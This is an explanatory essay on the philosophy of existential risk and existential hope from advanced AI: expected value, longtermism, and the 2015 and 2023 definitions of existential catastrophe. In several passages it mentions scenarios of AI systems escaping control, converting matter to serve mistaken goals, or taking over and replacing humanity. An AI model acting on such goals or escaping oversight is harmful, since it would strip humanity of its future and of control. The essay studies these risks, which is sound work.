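# Advanced AI and the cosmic endowment: existential risk and existential hope

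## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could in principle reach and use. It includes the Milky Way and some four billion other galaxies, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on an online forum. Humanity so far uses almost none of it. Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may do more than any other event to change how much of this endowment becomes something valuable. AI could ruin this prospect by killing humanity or permanently taking control from it. It could also secure the prospect by removing other dangers and supplying the technology to settle space. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) calls the chance of an enormous loss existential risk and the chance of an enormous gain existential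 hope.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens his short, much-cited paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) with the idea of "our great common endowment of negentropy". Negentropy is usable order, the opposite of entropy. A hot star in a cold sky has plenty of it and loses it by shining. Bostrom measures the loss in lives. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives, even if people remain biological, with ten billion of them around an average star.

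But using the endowment doesn't guarantee using it well. The EA Forum's *Universe's resources* entry treats the endowment as a stock of physical resources, which can serve any purpose. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a second paper from 2003, describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Such a machine would use the endowment thoroughly, but nearly all of the value would be lost. The number of stars a civilisation settles is therefore only a rough guide to what is at stake.

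### Expected value

Nobody knows how the future will go, so the argument uses expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose humanity has a 60 per cent chance of settling the galaxy and living well there, worth 100 on some scale, and a 40 per cent chance of dying out first, worth 0. The expected value of the future is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. An event that cut the chance of success to 30 per cent would halve the expected value, and one that raised the chance to 90 per cent would increase the value by half. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the claim that AI could have an effect this large, in either direction.

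Published calculations replace the 100 with a number so large that small probabilities dominate the result. Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* sets out a cautious version by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁷ lives. Even if humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Once they allow for the chance of settling space or creating digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

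A number that large makes almost any reduction in risk look cost-effective. Thornley gives the example of asteroids. Spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across would, on one estimate, lower the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. Multiplied by 10²⁴ lives, that comes to roughly 300,000 expected lives for every $100, against about 0.025 for the best charities that help people now. Many readers will distrust this reasoning because it tells people to pursue tiny probabilities of enormous value at the expense of near-certain good. Philosophers call this worry fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the relevant probabilities may not be so tiny. The second reply matters more for AI,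 because someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent can take it seriously without multiplying by an astronomical number of future lives.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a looser definition, requiring only that the systems can compete with people on the most economically valuable tasks, such as scientific research, designing products or running a business. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it could only play chess. It also excludes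 the scientific community, which achieves things no individual could but is too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

Bostrom argued that advanced AI could affect distant galaxies by speeding up research. A superintelligence would be a better scientist than any human, so it would accelerate every other technology, possibly leading to advanced weapons, an end to ageing and self-reproducing interstellar probes. It could also improve its own code and run as many copies of itself as the hardware allowed. 80,000 Hours makes the same argument in more economic terms. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, they help to build better systems, which do that research better still. This feedback loop is known as an intelligence explosion. The loop could stall, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that shortages of computing power, energy or data might slow it and that some physical or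 long-running tasks may be hard to automate.

In 2003 nobody knew how to build such machines. By December 2026 AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research, which is where the feedback loop would begin. 80,000 Hours notes that several AI models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours explaining a turn towards work on AI, MacAskill spoke of taking seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years.

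### Longtermism

Most people who make the claim about AI and the endowment are longtermists. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as, roughly, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. "Long-term" here means thousands or even millions of years, whereas ordinary long-range planning covers decades or perhaps a century.

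Strong longtermism goes further and makes impact on the far future the most important feature of what people do now. Greaves and MacAskill defend two versions of it. The first is about value, and holds that far-future effects do most to determine how good an action is. The second is about duty, and needs an extra premise because an action can have the best effects without anyone being obliged to perform it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when some actions have far better effects than the rest, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint, the agent ought to perform one of them.

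A person can accept the claim about AI without accepting longtermism, or the reverse. Someone might agree that AI will determine the future of the galaxy but think we owe nothing to people who may never exist, and a convinced longtermist might think that pandemics matter more than AI. In practice the two views support each other, because longtermists need examples of things people can do now with effects that do not fade. Greaves and MacAskill give two examples, preventing extinction and guiding the development of superintelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, the case for longtermism weakens too, and poverty, global health and climate change gain in relative priority. That seems right, although longtermists could still point to other risks, such as asteroids and engineered viruses.

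### Where the idea came from

The claim took shape over about a dozen years, largely in Bostrom's work. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the category of existential risks, dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. At that point, Bostrom's rough ranking of extinction scenarios by probability put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. The same paper recommended superintelligence as a technology worth having early, because it could help reduce the other risks. It also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

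A year later, *Astronomical Waste* estimated how much was at stake. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling space loses trillions of possible lives, but he argued that a utilitarian who counts all those lives should still care about safety first and speed hardly at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. If the settled future would run for one billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined this reasoning with a long analysis of how machine intelligence might escape control. In its closing pages, he named reducing existential risk and making good use of "humanity's cosmic endowment" as the principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular standpoint.

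AI has since moved up the ranking. Many longtermists now call it the leading source of existential risk this century, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. 80,000 Hours ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems in the world. It describes the alternatives much as Bostrom does, as either a flourishing civilisation that might spread to the stars or a catastrophe in which humans go extinct or permanently lose the ability to shape the future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) agree that AGI's arrival could be a turning point for the very long run, but they reject Maxipok. They expect some of the most valuable work to be improving futures that contain no catastrophe, for instance by spreading power more widely in the institutions that govern AGI.

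### Five premises

Stated in full, the claim needs five premises.

1. The endowment is large, and a civilisation from Earth could reach it.
2. AI could destroy the prospect of using it well.
3. AI could secure that prospect.
4. The outcome, good or bad, would last.
5. The difference between the outcomes matters morally.

The claim needs three of the five ideas to be true. The galaxies must be within reach, the effects of AI must last more than a few centuries, and the distant future must matter. The claim needs only one of the other two, the power to destroy and the power to secure, because either alone would make AI important. Even all five together don't show that AI changes the prospect more than any other event. To show that, defenders of the claim must also compare AI with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and whatever else could end or redirect civilisation.

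Whether the endowment is reachable depends on physics and engineering, including how fast space expands, how fast a probe could travel and how much energy a star gives off. Calculation can answer much of this, but not whether another civilisation is already out there. Bostrom noted that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have settled parts of it first. If the endowment is unreachable, the stakes are lower but do not disappear, since the figure of 100 trillion expected lives assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth.

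The evidence that AI could destroy the prospect is all indirect. Some of it is scenario analysis. In Bostrom's example from 2002, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A scenario like this can show that a danger is coherent, but not how probable it is. To judge the probability, researchers turn to technical arguments about how AI systems acquire goals, to forecasts, and to the behaviour of existing systems. Besides a machine's mistaken goals, the danger could come from builders, who might make a superintelligence that serves only themselves.

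The hopeful premise has had less scrutiny. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on AI risk, traces one version of it through six chains of argument from five speakers. The argument is that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that a superintelligence could neutralise such threats, and that AI is therefore more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The conclusion does not follow, because a system's ability to remove other dangers does not show how likely it is to be a danger itself. Bostrom's version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is more careful and depends on which technology comes first. If nanotechnology does, humanity must survive both nanotechnology and superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with nanotechnology, so humanity faces one major risk instead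 of two. But this assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence regardless, and it leaves open how much safer superintelligence would be if it were delayed. Scenarios can describe that trade-off, and formal models try to quantify it.

It is easy to accept that extinction would be permanent, but much harder to show that any future in which people or machines survive would be, since empires, constitutions and religions have all changed or vanished. The evidence on this is mainly technical and concerns whether AI could keep values or institutions fixed in a way that no human ruler has managed. MacAskill and Assadi call this lock-in, and suggest that once AGI exists, several other things could also become fixed, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

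The moral premise is a question of value theory, which measurement can't settle. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that a good life counts for no less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thought both assumptions could be weakened a good deal without changing the conclusion. Taking a person-affecting view makes a larger difference. On this view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, often those who already exist, so the trillions who might be born later aren't counted. The loss from extinction is then the early death of everyone alive, which Bostrom estimated in 2003 at about 40 lost years for each of six billion people. That would be a vast disaster, but one on the scale of world poverty and disease.

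The stakes of AI are still high on this view, because a superintelligence might extend the lives of people now living. The view also strengthens the case for building it quickly, since those people will otherwise grow old and die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question from this standpoint and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose condition is otherwise fatal. In many of the paper's models, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting.

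## Conceptual analysis: the 2015 definitions of existential risk and existential hope

Anyone who claims that AI could ruin or secure humanity's future has to explain what would count as either. Cotton-Barratt and Ord address this in a four-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. They first distinguish an existential risk from an existential catastrophe, the event it is a risk of. Defining the catastrophe is the hard part. They test two older definitions on short scenarios about a totalitarian government, find fault with both, and propose their own, based on expected value.

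### Extinction and lost potential

Definition (i), the simplest, describes an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Extinction is easy to understand, and there is little room to argue about whether it has happened. The word "descendants" also avoids a problem that Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, raised for definitions that mention only the human species. Torres imagined *Homo sapiens* evolving over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Our species would then be extinct, but nobody would have reason to regret it.

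Cotton-Barratt and Ord think definition (i), the extinction definition, is too narrow, and they use Example A to show why. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the air with ash, farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under this definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the worst of the damage came with the regime, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually, and guarding only against the volcano would not have changed that.

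Definition (ii) comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which defines an existential risk as a threat of either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Bostrom includes the word "premature" because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. If humanity dies out only then, having realised a good part of its potential, he calls that an existential success.

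The part about potential covers futures in which humanity survives. Humanity might never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity but use it poorly, for example by replacing people with machines that have no conscious experience, leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth. Or it might start well and lose everything later. Bostrom's definition therefore correctly places the catastrophe in Example A at the moment when the regime takes over.

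In Example B, a totalitarian regime again controls the Earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If we say that the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, because the loss may not be permanent, we ignore that people have the same reasons to prevent it as in Example A. If we say that it is one, and humanity later escapes, we have to accept that a permanent loss turned out not to be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and the takeover greatly reduces it without eliminating it.

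In 2013, Bostrom called a future irremediably flawed when nobody can feasibly put it right. A defender could argue that a slight chance of escape does not make escape feasible, but this depends on a judgement about how likely escape is, so it still brings probability into the definition. Torres found another difficulty with the word "permanent". If civilisation were crippled for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not have been permanent, so under the definition no existential catastrophe would have occurred.

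### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own definition, (iii), replaces potential with expected value. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is an average over possible futures, so it can fall sharply without reaching zero. The definition can therefore count a regime as an existential catastrophe even if people might escape it.

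Example B can be illustrated with invented figures. A free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 1, and humanity has a 5 per cent chance of escape once the regime is in power. If the regime has about a 57 per cent chance of never arising, expected value before the takeover is about 60. After the takeover, it falls to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95. If the regime then makes escape impossible, expected value falls to 1. If people escape instead, it rises to 100, or slightly less if the regime might return.

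| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 60 | about 6 | catastrophe: 90% lost |
| The chance of escape disappears | about 6 | 1 | another catastrophe: 83% of the remainder lost |
| Humanity escapes instead | about 6 | about 100 | eucatastrophe: a roughly 17-fold gain |

If a world enters the regime and then loses its chance of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes. If it escapes instead, it has suffered only one, the takeover, which still counts as a catastrophe even though the later gain makes up for it.

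Losing the chance of escape removes about 5 points of value, compared with 54 for the takeover. It still counts as an existential catastrophe because the fraction lost is measured against the value left just before the event. The supervolcano in Example A also counts, since it removes the last point. Anyone deciding which event to prevent therefore needs to know the absolute size of each loss as well as the fraction.

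The expected gain also equals the expected loss. Starting from 5.95, a 5 per cent chance of gaining 94.05 points is an expected gain of 4.7 points, and a 95 per cent chance of losing 4.95 points is an expected loss of the same size. The two would match with any figures, because today's expected value is already the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible values. Under the regime, a small hope of a vast gain and a large risk of a modest loss therefore describe the same uncertainty.

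When Cotton-Barratt and Ord presented their definitions on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that an improbable but hugely valuable outcome can dominate an expected value. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of settling other galaxies, worth a million, and will otherwise live well on Earth, worth 100. The expected value is 10,099. An event that rules out settlement reduces this to 100, a loss of 99 per cent, even though life on Earth may go on as before. The reader was not sure this should be called a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had this kind of case in mind, and that the term should cover a halt to progress even if billions of people go on to live good lives.

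If most of the future's expected value lies in the distant galaxies of the cosmic endowment, then under the 2015 definition almost anything that cuts us off from them is an existential catastrophe, even if life on Earth remains pleasant. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject either the value placed on those galaxies or the definition's use of expected value.

### Eucatastrophe and existential hope

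Cotton-Barratt and Ord call escape from the regime an existential eucatastrophe, which they define in (iv) as an event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before". Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

The word "eucatastrophe" joins the Greek *eu-*, meaning good, to "catastrophe" in its old dramatic sense of a sudden turn. Tolkien coined it in *On Fairy Stories* for the moment when a fairy tale turns towards its happy ending. The essay began as a lecture in 1939 and was published in 1947, according to Flieger's introduction of the same title. For Tolkien, the turn depends on a real possibility of sorrow and failure, and it is a grace "never to be counted on to recur". Cotton-Barratt and Ord keep only the turn for the better. Their eucatastrophe can happen without prior danger, and they urge people to work towards one.

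Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. They add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. That qualification matters because a step that was almost certain to happen barely changes expected value when it does. Suppose a step has probability *p*, and the future is worth *V* if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. The step then raises expected value from *pV* to *V*, multiplying it by 1/*p*. If *p* is one in a thousand, expected value rises a thousandfold.

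The report generalises from these cases to any "great filter", a term from the economist Robin Hanson. His *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, including self-reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals. As far as anyone can see, no civilisation around any other star has completed the sequence, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Getting past an improbable step is an existential eucatastrophe by the 1/*p* rule.

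It is hard to tell which steps were improbable. Hanson's model shows that life didn't necessarily arise easily, even though it may have appeared within about half a billion years of the Earth's cooling. In the model, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the three hardest take about the same time, averaging between 0.20 and 0.24 hours each. Likewise, on a planet where every step succeeded, a step that happened quickly may still have been very unlikely.

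If much of the Great Filter still lies ahead, humanity can hope for large eucatastrophes, but only because its present prospects are poor. Hanson thought evidence of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our chances of going further. More generally, an event can multiply a world's expected value many times over only if that value starts far below the maximum. If it is already 60 out of a possible 100, no event could multiply it tenfold.

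Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that the word "eucatastrophe" is not strictly necessary. Bostrom's definition compares the future with the best that humanity could achieve, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe. But they think people reason more naturally about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on some planet and never did, it seems odd to describe billions of empty years as one long catastrophe, and clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen.

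This emphasis on events makes slow losses harder to classify. An expected value that shrinks by 4.5 per cent a year falls from 60 to 6 in fifty years, although it never loses a large fraction in any single year. Treating the whole half-century as an event would allow almost anything to count as one. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* favours a broad reading that includes slow catastrophes and ones that nobody notices. It gives the example of a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI leads the world astray without any single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

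Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes, and they think some already do. Some organisations try to identify and avert particular threats. Others try to prepare the world for whatever comes, which the report describes as increasing existential hope. The LessWrong announcement cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of reducing risk and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example of increasing hope, and added that an institute trying to build safe AI was doing both. The line between reducing risk and increasing hope is blurred, and Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that preparing for future dangers is also a way of reducing risk.

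One reader worried that the language of hope might encourage people to each pursue a personal eucatastrophe. This reader argued that the best opportunity to influence the future would come with the creation of AI, and that people should then cooperate to reduce risk. The reply was that attention to risks alone might lead people to favour direct countermeasures when it would be better to aim for some good intermediate state.

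The reader's worry is justified if people pursue existential hope alone. Suppose expected value is 60 and somebody starts a reckless AI project with a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth nothing. Expected value drops to 30. It could now more than triple, to 100, but only because the project first halved it. Expected value is a better guide than existential hope because it includes what the project puts at risk.

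Foresight Institute has since used "existential hope" more loosely, as the name of a programme with a podcast on which experts describe the positive futures they would like to see.

### What the definitions leave open

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. They deliberately left the word open so that the definition would not depend on one moral theory. People with different values can therefore classify the same event differently. Readers on LessWrong suggested that conclusive proof that Christianity was a hoax might be an existential catastrophe for a believer, and that a world war might look like good news to somebody awaiting the Rapture. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the classification depends on the moral framework, and granted that the extinction definition has the advantage here.

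In another of Torres's thought experiments, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its descendants make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Torres argues that this is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording, because intelligent life from Earth survives and fulfils its potential. Under the expected-value definition, whether it is one depends on how much the happiness of these minds is worth. Someone who counts that happiness in full might call the outcome a eucatastrophe.

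*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, warns that abstract definitions often mask moral assumptions, and recommends separating the study of extinction from the ethics of extinction. Researchers can do that with the extinction definition but not with the expected-value definition, which classifies nothing until someone supplies a measure of value, though this requirement makes it obvious where the moral judgement enters.

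Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the probabilities in their definitions are meant to be objective, because otherwise bad news could itself count as a catastrophe. Suppose astronomers discover that a comet is almost certain to hit the Earth. People's estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery has done no damage. With objective probabilities, the comet had already lowered expected value before anyone saw it.

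Bostrom's papers define existential risk in terms of the probabilities that people have reason to assign. Before the first atomic explosion, some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time. In the 2013 paper, he compares such cases to an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside. If we used objective probabilities instead, the test would not count as an existential risk, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

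Objective probabilities seem better suited to saying when a catastrophe took place, and Bostrom's to deciding what to do. As a compromise, Cotton-Barratt suggested on LessWrong imagining the probabilities that a well but not perfectly informed outside observer would assign. The answer then depends on how much the observer knows. One who knew enough physics would have dismissed the fear about the atmosphere, while one who knew only what the bomb's designers knew might not have.

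Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say how large a "large fraction" is. Readers on LessWrong discussed the wording "most expected value", which suggests a threshold of one half. Greaves considers both 50 and 90 per cent reasonable. An event that reduced expected value from 60 to 25 would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

The threshold also affects how we classify past events. One reader proposed the Toba supervolcano as a historical existential catastrophe, arguing that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived. Another responded that if the eruption gave humanity a probability *P* of dying out, it removed a fraction *P* of the expected value. On that reasoning, Toba meets the 50 per cent threshold only if extinction was at least as likely as survival, in which case the recovery would have been a eucatastrophe.

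Measuring a loss as a fraction of expected value stops making sense when expected value is negative. Suppose life under the regime is so miserable that its value is −50 instead of 1. The takeover now reduces expected value from 60 to −42.5, a loss of more than the whole. If the chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls to −50, which is clearly worse, but there was no positive value left to lose a fraction of. If a supervolcano then kills everyone, expected value rises from −50 to 0, so extinction meets the definition of a eucatastrophe.

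Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choice to die out should not count as an existential disaster. In a 2013 paper, he instead counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even a relatively benign one, but denied that such catastrophes are bad by definition.

Even with positive values, the fraction of expected value lost depends on where the scale's zero point is. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome would not change their ranking, but the takeover in the original example would then reduce expected value from 160 to about 106, a loss of only about a third. The report does not specify a zero point. Greaves later supplies one by measuring the value of the future against immediate and painless extinction.

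These difficulties don't arise in most discussions, because the definitions usually agree on whether something is an existential risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore advise people to say "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, since "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis repeats the advice and gives an example of the confusion the jargon can cause. A paper on pandemics assumed that each one had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which could mean a chance of extinction or a chance of a chance of extinction. "Extinction risk" is the right term for an AI system that might kill everyone, but it doesn't cover one that might keep people alive under a regime they could never escape.

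## Conceptual analysis: later corrections to the definitions

Under the 2015 definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Anyone who applies this has to decide whose probabilities to use and what it means for an event to "cause" a loss. Greaves addressed both problems in 2023. Her preferred definition is close to the original, but she had to reject several natural readings of it. The hardest case is a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent and keeps this secret.

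### Actual and expected losses

A simpler definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's actual value, rather than its expected value. Philosophers call this definition ex post, because whether an event qualifies depends on its results. Under the expected-value definition, which is ex ante, it depends on the prospects at the time.

Suppose a government uses AI to take over the world, and its rule looks permanent. Under the ex post definition, nobody can be sure yet that a catastrophe has happened. If the regime collapses after ten years and humanity goes on to flourish, the takeover was not a catastrophe. This uncertainty is not a serious problem, because people can still judge beforehand that the takeover would very probably be a catastrophe, and try to prevent it.

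Trivial actions raise a more awkward problem. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and eventually which children they conceive. If one of those children founded a permanent dictatorship, helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe, judged by its results. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but harmless in practice, since walking past would have been just as likely to lead to disaster.

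One way to exclude such cases is to count only harm that is part of the event itself, such as the drownings in a tsunami. But most of the loss from extinction is the loss of future centuries, so this test would exclude extinction too. Another way is to count only losses that are a reasonably predictable result of the event. This excludes the road crossing, but a predictable loss of value is almost the same as a loss of expected value. Greaves therefore prefers the ex ante definition, though she regards the ex post one as a reasonable alternative.

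### Extinction as the baseline

Greaves's baseline of immediate, painless extinction solves the problem with the zero point, because it counts only the value that would be lost if humanity died out. In the earlier example of a totalitarian takeover, adding 100 to the value of every outcome shrank the loss from 90 per cent to about a third. Greaves's measure subtracts the value of extinction, which also rises by 100, so the value at stake before the takeover is 160 − 100 = 60. The takeover removes about 54 of that, so the loss is 90 per cent again.

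The baseline also excludes unrelated events from the calculation. For example, the happiness of a distant alien civilisation that will never meet us would cancel out, because it would exist whether or not we survive. The welfare of animals and of any minds we create counts to the extent that it depends on our survival.

"Humanity" here means intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, though even this definition is slightly too narrow. Greaves imagines that an AI with no feelings takes over, humanity goes extinct, and the AI then creates many beings with very good lives. On an impartial view, this need not be an existential catastrophe. It would be one if the AI instead filled the galaxies with factories that benefited nobody.

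Using extinction as a baseline assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad. Some person-affecting views cast doubt on this, as do views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. So does the argument that the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the value of all human lives. People with these views may still think a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe, but they need a different baseline to compare it with. For those worried about animals, Greaves suggests one that counts only the value of the human lives lost.

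### Conditioning, imaging and the secret lock-in

Expected value also requires probabilities. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has assessed that support correctly. If we instead used each person's own degree of confidence, a bad day that left someone more pessimistic about the future might count as an existential catastrophe. Evidential probabilities can still differ between people with different evidence, and they change as new evidence comes in, so whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on who is judging it and when.

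We cannot always measure the damage an event does by waiting for it to happen and seeing how far expected value falls. After extinction, nobody is left to have any evidence. The method also fails when the evidence and the damage come at different times, as in a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows. If the public later finds out, expected value falls sharply, although the discovery itself makes nothing worse.

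We therefore need a way to suppose that an event happens and work out what follows, without waiting for anyone to notice it. There are two main candidates.

Conditioning on an event means discarding every possibility in which it does not happen, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 100 per cent. People usually update on news this way. If a friend comes in with a wet umbrella, you discard the possibilities in which the umbrella is dry, and most of those that remain include rain.

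Counterfactual imaging moves probability between possibilities instead of discarding it. For each possibility in which the event doesn't happen, we ask what would have followed if it had, and move the probability there. The probability of anything the event could not have caused stays the same. If somebody had poured water on the umbrella, it would be wet, but rain would be no more likely.

Invented figures can illustrate how the two operations differ in Secret lock-in. Suppose the public's evidence supports a 20 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 5 if the regime is permanent and 80 if people might overthrow it. The event is that the public discovers convincing evidence that the regime is permanent. Such evidence is occasionally misleading.

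| Possibility | Value | Probability now | After conditioning on the discovery | After imaging on the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and the public finds evidence | 5 | 10% | 91% | 20% |
| Permanent, and the public finds nothing | 5 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Not permanent, but misleading evidence turns up | 80 | 1% | 9% | 80% |
| Not permanent, and no such evidence turns up | 80 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
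| **Expected value** | | **65** | **about 12** | **65** |

Conditioning treats the discovery as evidence that the regime is permanent. Expected value falls by 82 per cent, so at a threshold of one half the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Under imaging, the discovery doesn't change expected value, because finding the evidence does not make the regime permanent. Imaging on the permanence itself reduces expected value from 65 to 5, a loss of 92 per cent. Imaging therefore counts the regime's permanence as the catastrophe rather than the discovery, as most people would.

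The 80 per cent in the last column looks odd, because it implies that the evidence would probably be misleading. The reason is that imaging, by design, excludes reasoning from an effect back to its cause, such as inferring from the discovery of the evidence that the regime is almost certainly permanent. Imaging does include anything that the discovery would cause. If the news made the resistance give up, expected value would fall, and the discovery would count as harmful to that extent.

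Greaves writes the definition as an inequality. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>])

*V* is the value of the future, and E[*V*, *p*] is its expected value given the evidential probabilities *p*. The probabilities after imaging on *C* are *p*<sub>C</sub>, and those after imaging on immediate, painless extinction are *p*<sub>X</sub>. The left side is the value that the event removes. The bracket on the right is all the value at stake, and α is the fraction of it that counts as large, such as 0.5 or 0.9. For a definition based on conditioning, we replace *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>X</sub> with the probabilities conditional on *C* and *X*.

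Decision theorists use the same two operations to analyse Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take just that box and not the smaller sum beside it. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the fortune is there. Imaging favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the box. Philosophers still disagree about which is right, and Greaves presents her preference for imaging as a judgement rather than a proof.

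She also accepts that it matters little in practice. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would not lead people to waste money trying to prevent it, because whatever made bad news less likely would make good news less likely too. Even so, it would be unfortunate to use the same word for a dangerous AI system and for the investigation that exposes it.

Imaging has its own problem with catastrophes that people already know about. Suppose a dictatorship became permanent in 2010, and people have known this ever since. By 2023, their evidence already includes it, so imaging on it changes nothing and the event no longer seems to qualify as an existential catastrophe. Greaves replies that we should use the probabilities from just before the event. She compares this to the "problem of old evidence" in the philosophy of science, where a theory can seem to gain no support from facts that scientists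 already knew.

Objective chances would avoid these complications. A regime's chance of lasting forever can be close to 1 even if nobody has evidence of it, so the catastrophe occurs when the chance changes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked for objective probabilities, but it is hard to say which chances these are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a chance of 1, and nothing could change the future's expected value.

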